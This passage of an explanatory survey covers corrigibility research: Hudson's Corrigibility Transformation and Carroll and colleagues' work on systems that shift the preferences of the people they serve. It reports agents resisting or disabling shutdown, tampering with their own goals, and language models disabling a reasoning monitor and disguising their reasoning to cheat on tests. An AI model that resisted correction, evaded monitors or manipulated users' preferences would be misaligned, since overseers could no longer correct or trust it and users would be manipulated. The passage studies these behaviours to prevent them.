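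Armstrong warns that if the agent becomes certain that $X$ will happen, it has to calculate the average utility of worlds it considers impossible, which means dividing zero by zero. He recommends tying $X$ to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. He also warns that an agent that rewrites itself might drop the adjustment, for example because another agent has sworn to destroy any AI that uses it. *Corrigibility* reports no proposal that met all of its authors' requirements.

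### Rewarding the agent as though it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026; first appeared October 2025) instead lets the agent refuse changes to its goal without penalty, then rewards it for not refusing.

Hudson's example is an agent that heads for a target and must cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. A button elsewhere disables these requests. The designers want the agent to go straight to the target and shut down if asked. If the agent can refuse a request, it refuses. If the designers forbid refusal, it presses the button first. If they reward shutdown, it lingers on the tile to trigger a request.

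The transformation first adds a choice to each action, so that $a_0$ means "do $a$ and refuse any update" and $a_1$ means "do $a$ and accept". Since refusing costs nothing, the agent would waste effort by preventing requests in any other way. Then the transformation replaces the original goal $G$ with a new reward:

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot [\,i = 1\,].$$

Here $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the action's long-run value under the original goal if the agent refused updates, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting them. The agent has a discount factor of zero, so it considers only this immediate reward. It still takes later consequences into account, because the reward is itself a forecast of long-run value.

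Suppose that reaching the target is worth 10, that $\gamma$ is 0.9 under the original goal, and that the direct route takes five steps and the detour to the button eight. The tile triggers a request 90% of the time, and $\delta$ is 1:

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Press the button first and refuse | 4.3 | 4.3 |
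| Press the button first and accept | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Go directly and accept | 0.6 | 6.9 |

The intended plan has moved from last place to first.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent would choose the same actions even with a guarantee that its goal would survive every update sent through designated channels. The realistic chess player fails this test because, with such a guarantee, it would stop trying to lock out the engineers. By Theorem 3.1, a transformed goal passes, because the agent already receives the value of refusing whether or not it refuses, so the guarantee makes no difference. Hudson also proves that, up to the first request for an update, the transformed agent does as well by the original goal as the untransformed one.

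A separate test detects a motive to change one's own goal. For each action, let $s'_{G'}$ be a resulting state in which the goal has changed to $G'$, and let $s'_G$ be the same state with the goal kept. The test replaces the value of the changed state with

$$\min\left[\,R(s,a,s'_{G'}) + \gamma V(s'_{G'}),\;\; R(s,a,s'_G) + \gamma V(s'_G)\,\right],$$

which caps it at the value of keeping the goal. If this alters the set of best actions, the goal gives the agent an incentive for goal tampering.

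For the hedonistic chess player, installing "return 1" is worth 10 and keeping the goal is worth 5. The cap lowers the rewrite's value to 5, so the rewrite is no longer better than keeping the goal, and the test detects the incentive. For the realistic player, the rewrite is worth 1.4 and the cap changes nothing. The test therefore detects agents that gain from a new goal but not agents that resist losing their current one, which is why Hudson also needs the definition of corrigibility.

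Transformed goals do not create an incentive for goal tampering (Theorem 4.1), because the agent receives its reward after it selects an action but before it carries the action out. A rewrite therefore comes too late to affect the score for that step, and no later step counts. A discount factor of zero would not be enough by itself. The hedonistic agent's new function already scores the step at which the agent installs it, so even a completely short-sighted hedonistic agent would choose "return 1". The theorem also covers some agents that learn the wrong goal in training, such as one that comes to value the reward signal itself, provided their goal keeps the same timing and agrees with the transformed goal as long as nobody changes it.

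These proofs depend on several assumptions. The original goal must place no value on which goal the agent has. An action must lead to the same outcomes whatever the agent's goal is, except perhaps in how often the goal survives, which means people can't treat the agent differently because of its goal. Blocking updates by any means other than refusal must leave the agent at least slightly worse off, because the transformation doesn't discourage methods that have no downside for the agent. The protection also covers only designated channels, so the agent may still resist a correction that arrives another way.

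An extension of the transformation penalises the agent for creating successors that would resist correction, but it assumes a list of the actions that create them. In complicated tasks, designers would also have to estimate $Q_G$ with a neural network. The estimate must stay accurate for refusals, even though a well-trained agent stops making them. Hudson suggests that during training, an action that accepts updates should at first accept them only some of the time, so that the network can learn what refusal leads to.

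Hudson tested the transformation on two small grids. One had a shutdown tile of the kind described above and a second tile whose shutdown signals the agent was free to block. When only the first tile was active, transformed agents accepted shutdown in 92% of 64 training runs, compared with 8% for agents with the original goal. A large reward for shutting down raised the 8% only to 9%. Agents that couldn't refuse pressed a button to disable the tile in about 80% of runs, as the theory predicts.

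In the other grid, an agent collected fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make it avoid unripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted the update in 95% to 98% of trials, compared with about 5% for standard agents. Giving agents a large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well where fruit was plentiful, but those agents accepted the update in only 74% of trials where fruit was scarce.

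In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models (Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo) programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop the code from running if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt explained how to disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time on average. With a prompt meant to express the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

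This is weak evidence for the transformation, because the new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". Models that were only following instructions would produce the same drop. The fall in disguised reasoning is more interesting, since every version of the prompt said that disguise could help to avoid detection and none forbade it. However, nearly all of the disguising came from Kimi-K2.5. Hudson proposes applying the transformation in training instead, which would test whether a language model can acquire the goal rather than just obey a description of it.

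## Systems that are scored by people's changing preferences

Most of the learning agents above treat a person's goal as a fact to discover. But people's preferences change, and a system that deals with someone every day can change them. If the system measures the person's satisfaction at each moment by the preferences they have then, its scoring rule is nearly the same as the hedonistic agent's, except that the changeable utility function belongs to a human. Uninfluenceable learning doesn't solve this, because it needs a goal that the system's actions cannot change.

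### Parfit's drug

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself. The desire would become very painful if you left it unfulfilled for an hour, but you have a lifetime supply of the drug. Otherwise, your days go on as before.

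The case tests theories on which a person's life goes better the more of their desires are fulfilled. Parfit calls such a theory Summative if it adds up all the desires, weighted by strength. Suppose each day's fulfilled craving adds 10 and your weaker wish to be free of the addiction subtracts 2. By this theory you are 8 better off every day, so the person who made you an addict has made your life better. Parfit finds this implausible, arguing that having these strong desires and fulfilling them is in no way better for you.

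Ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have does not repair the theory. Someone in great pain strongly desires to be out of that state, and would prefer not to have that desire. If the theory ignored it, it could not count great pain as bad. Parfit therefore favours Global theories, which count only preferences about a whole life, or about part of one considered as a whole. For example, you would prefer not to become an addict, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. Your morning cravings don't count separately, because you took them into account when you formed those preferences.

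In this case, you hold the same view of the addiction before and after the injection. Influence can also change a person's view of their whole life, and then Global theories help less. Parfit gives a harmless example in which he could go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear*, and would not regret either choice. If he would be only mildly glad of the party but extremely glad of the play, he says, the play gives him the better evening. For a system that can shape how glad people are, this reasoning would favour whatever produces the most enthusiastic converts. But Parfit supposes that he knows what both evenings would be like, and a convert may be badly mistaken about what they have been converted to.

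### Scoring each step by the person at that step

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formulates the problem in terms of reinforcement learning. At each step $t$, the world has a state $s_t$ and the person has a "cognitive state" $\theta_t$, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge the system's actions. Those actions can change both states. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, which can score any step, even one at which the person is in a different cognitive state.

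The model leaves open which reward function should score which step. One answer is to use the person's preferences at the time, which gives the "real-time reward" over a run of $H$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

When its reward program can change, a standard reinforcement learning agent maximises a sum of the same form, with the program's settings in place of $\theta_t$. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to maximising real-time reward. The systems' reward is usually a click or another sign of engagement, and users click on what they want at that moment.

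In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob's two reward functions are as follows:

| Bob's state | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

The first act of influence scores −100, because Bob still has his natural preferences. Each later one scores 100. Over $H$ steps, influencing Bob every time earns $100(H-2)$, and leaving him alone earns $10H$. Influence earns less over two steps (0 compared with 20) but more over three (100 compared with 30), and it is optimal for every longer horizon.

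The hedonistic agent never takes an initial loss from changing its utility function, because the new function already scores the step at which the agent installs it. Under real-time reward, Bob's old preferences still score one step of the change, so a very short-sighted system would not influence him. If the system instead scored every step by Bob's preferences at the end of the run, influencing him would be optimal even with a single step, with a reward of 100 rather than 10.

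Over ten steps, the verdict depends entirely on who is scoring:

| Plan | Real-time reward | Scored by natural Bob | Scored by Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show conspiracy theories | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always do nothing | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |

No plan is best by both of Bob's reward functions. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous.

The figure of 800 also assumes that natural Bob and the conspiracy theorist report their feelings on the same scale. If the theorist's numbers were a twentieth as large, influence would earn only 5 per step after the first, and leaving Bob alone would always be better. One could argue that if natural Bob loathed the prospect, he would report a score below −100, and a lower one still for a longer run. According to the paper, the theorist could then raise his own numbers in reply, and the two would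 keep reporting more extreme scores without end.

### When influence pays

Theorem 1 generalises the example to a class of cases with two sets of preferences. The person starts with the original set. A particular action, taken in a state the system can reach, switches them to the new set, and nothing switches them back. There are finitely many states, and the outcome of every action is certain.

The condition compares two long-run averages of reward per step. The first is what the system can get after the switch, scored by the new preferences, and the second is the most it can get without ever making the switch, scored by the original preferences. If the first is higher by some fixed margin, then for a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward influences the person.

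The reason is that the switch lowers the score once, while the gain recurs. Compared with leaving Bob alone, the first act of influence scores 110 lower and each later one scores 90 higher, so two further steps more than make up the loss. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because his original preferences return if the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is the same. A patient enough system will accept the initial loss however much a person dislikes the change beforehand. The condition depends only on whether the system can score more highly by the new preferences, not on whether they are better or worse for the person.

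Shortening a system's planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it removes the incentive to change a person's preferences slowly for a later reward. But it can also leave the later harms of influence out of the system's calculations. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a recommender that looks one step ahead chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason, with success. They warn that a longer horizon could also make habit-forming strategies available to the system.

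In one constructed case, influence gives a reward of -10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third, falling by 1 each step after that. Doing nothing gives 1 per step. Influence is optimal for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

### Why initial preferences are a weaker standard for people

The remedy for the hedonistic agent was to score the whole future by its current utility function. The corresponding remedy here is to score every step by the preferences the person has at the start, $R_{\theta_0}$. A system scored this way leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state.

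Designers supply an artificial agent's initial function to express what they want, which is a reason to give it this authority. Bob's initial preferences are only the ones he happened to have when the system was switched on, and nobody chose them as a standard for the rest of his life. If he was already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system earns 100 per step by feeding him more conspiracy theories. If he later drifted back to his natural state, the system would draw him in again. Asking him for his preferences again from time to time might not free him, because a Bob who has been kept a conspiracy theorist would ask to stay one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Another of their examples is a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy thoughts, and encourages those thoughts when he might have come to question them.

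A system scored by a person's initial preferences may still change those preferences. In the paper's "reluctant poet" example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing this ambition. An AI assistant can motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it at −10 per step. But by his initial preferences, the best plan is to push him into poetry and keep pushing him. In examples with the same structure, the later person can be arbitrarily unhappy.

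A realistic agent avoids this kind of change in itself, because its successor would stop working towards the original goal. The assistant has no such reason to prevent Derek's change of heart, because it will keep acting on his old ambition after he loses it. The preferences are Derek's but the assistant is the one acting on them, so it can satisfy his earlier preferences even when this frustrates his later ones.

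The example comes from Parfit's own life. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he would later stop wanting it. He did stop, though he never came to think poetry less worthwhile. He expects most people to find it hard to believe that his old desire gives him a reason to write poems now. The reluctant poet is a harsher case against old desires, because in Parfit's version nobody pushes him and he doesn't come to hate writing.

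Parfit treats desires that rest on values or ideals differently. For these desires, he argues, a rational person gives priority to the values they now accept over those they expect to hold later. This supports natural Bob's refusal to become a conspiracy theorist. But once he has become one, the theorist's values get the same priority, so an outside system can't use Parfit's argument to decide which Bob to serve.

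A system could instead replan at every step, scoring the whole plan by the person's latest preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe this as essentially the TI-ignoring rule from work on reward tampering. Replanning reduces both problems. The system would leave Bob alone if he drifted back to his natural state, and it would stop pressing Derek once he disliked being a poet. But it would still lead Derek to become a poet, and it would still feed Bob conspiracy theories for as long as he remained a conspiracy theorist.

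### Between unwanted influence and inaction

The paper compares eight objectives in all. With a horizon of more than two steps, and with Bob starting in his natural state, they recommend the following:

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | What the system does to Bob | What it does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Shows him conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
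| Final reward | The person's at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
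| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with no regard for later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers select | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

The two objectives that leave both men alone do not solve the problem, as another of the paper's examples shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once a nudge has energised her, she is glad of them and wants more. The numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two alike, and a rule that protects Bob also stops the trainer from nudging Diana.

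Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, though the nudge could also be called paternalistic. To get both results, designers have to decide which influence is legitimate, and they can't derive that from the model. They can do this by hand for two examples, but hardly for every hobby, holiday and political party that a social media feed might bring to someone's attention. They can always rewrite the problem with one fixed reward function that takes the whole history into account, but somebody still has to choose that function.

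ParetoUD tries to avoid the choice by requiring agreement. The system may adopt a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among those policies, it picks one where any improvement under one set of preferences would make things worse under another. This allows influence that everyone involved welcomes, including the person's possible later selves. For Bob and Diana, though, only inaction qualifies. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be worth asking whether to build the system at all.

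Requiring agreement can also permit influence that looks dubious. In an example from the paper's appendix, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always drinks one less than he aims for. By making him anxious about dehydration, an AI can get him to aim for three and so drink two. ParetoUD recommends this, although the man's score by his preferences at the time falls from −1 to −5. Each set of preferences ranks two units of water above one, but applies its own level of anxiety to both options, so the increase in anxiety never counts. The paper lists this result as hard to assess.

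### Judging by people's present values

An earlier proposal uses people's present values but updates them as time passes. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015) considers an agent that might raise its reward by altering the humans who provide it. In his proposal, the agent learns a model of the world, including its people. It then simulates people at some moment, has them picture a course of events, and combines the values they assign to it.

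The designers must choose which moment's preferences the agent uses. If it always uses people's preferences from just before each action, its standard keeps up with humanity's changing values, but the agent gains by making people easier to please. If every evaluation behind a decision uses people's preferences from one fixed date, the agent gains nothing by changing anyone. The designers would then need a rule that moves the date forward to keep up with changing values, and the agent would have a reason to delete that rule, much as a realistic agent resists a new goal.

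Hibbard chooses the first option and adds a test. For each past action, the agent scores the events that followed it twice, once by the values people held just before the action and once by the values they held at some later time:

$$\delta = (\text{score by later values}) - (\text{score by earlier values}).$$

A positive $\delta$ suggests that the action raised the score by changing people. The strictest version gives an action a value of 0, the lowest possible, if $\delta$ is positive at any later time. For example, if people would have scored the outcome at 0.3 before the action and score it at 0.8 afterwards, the action gets a value of 0. If they score it at 0.2 afterwards, its value stays at 0.3. Two looser versions use the average of $\delta$ over time, or its trend.

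This would remove the reward for turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but also the reward for nudging Diana. The test compares people before and after an action, not with and without it, so it also penalises an action when people come to like the outcome for reasons unrelated to the action. A good music teacher would fail the test if pupils came to value their lessons more. The test also permits changes that make people harder to please.

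The agent also has to generalise from past actions that earned 0 to future actions it should avoid. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will do so correctly, and suggests that designers might instead estimate the probability that it will.

### A simulated recommender

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives the best numerical illustration, using recommenders trained on simulated users. Preferences and content are both represented as directions, and users value content more the closer its direction is to that of their preferences. Users drift towards preferences that they expect the recommendations to satisfy. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their preferences were in either of two regions, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users' preferences there.

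They then scored each recommender's choices by users' current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

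The standard reinforcement learning system moved users into one region of preference space. These users were the most satisfied of the three groups when judged by their final preferences, but the same recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less far.

The penalised system gave equal weight to all three scores in training, so its good results on the last two are expected. Its engagement result is more informative, because it earned about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised system.

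A real company can't look up its users' preferences, so the researchers also tested a method that doesn't require access to them. They trained a neural network on records of what users had seen and chosen, then trained recommenders on users simulated by this network. On the original simulated users, the penalised recommender still scored 5.48 by current preferences and 5.61 by initial ones, while an unpenalised one scored 6.40 and −1.24. The method assumes that the company knows roughly how preferences lead to choices.

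These results show that ordinary training can produce a system that shifts people's preferences when it has an incentive to. They can't show how common such incentives are, because the researchers built one into the simulation, and real people's preferences depend on much more than the content in a feed. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether recommenders in actual use learn to influence people in harmful ways over the long term. The cases they considered documented were simpler, such as clickbait and chatbots that flatter their users.
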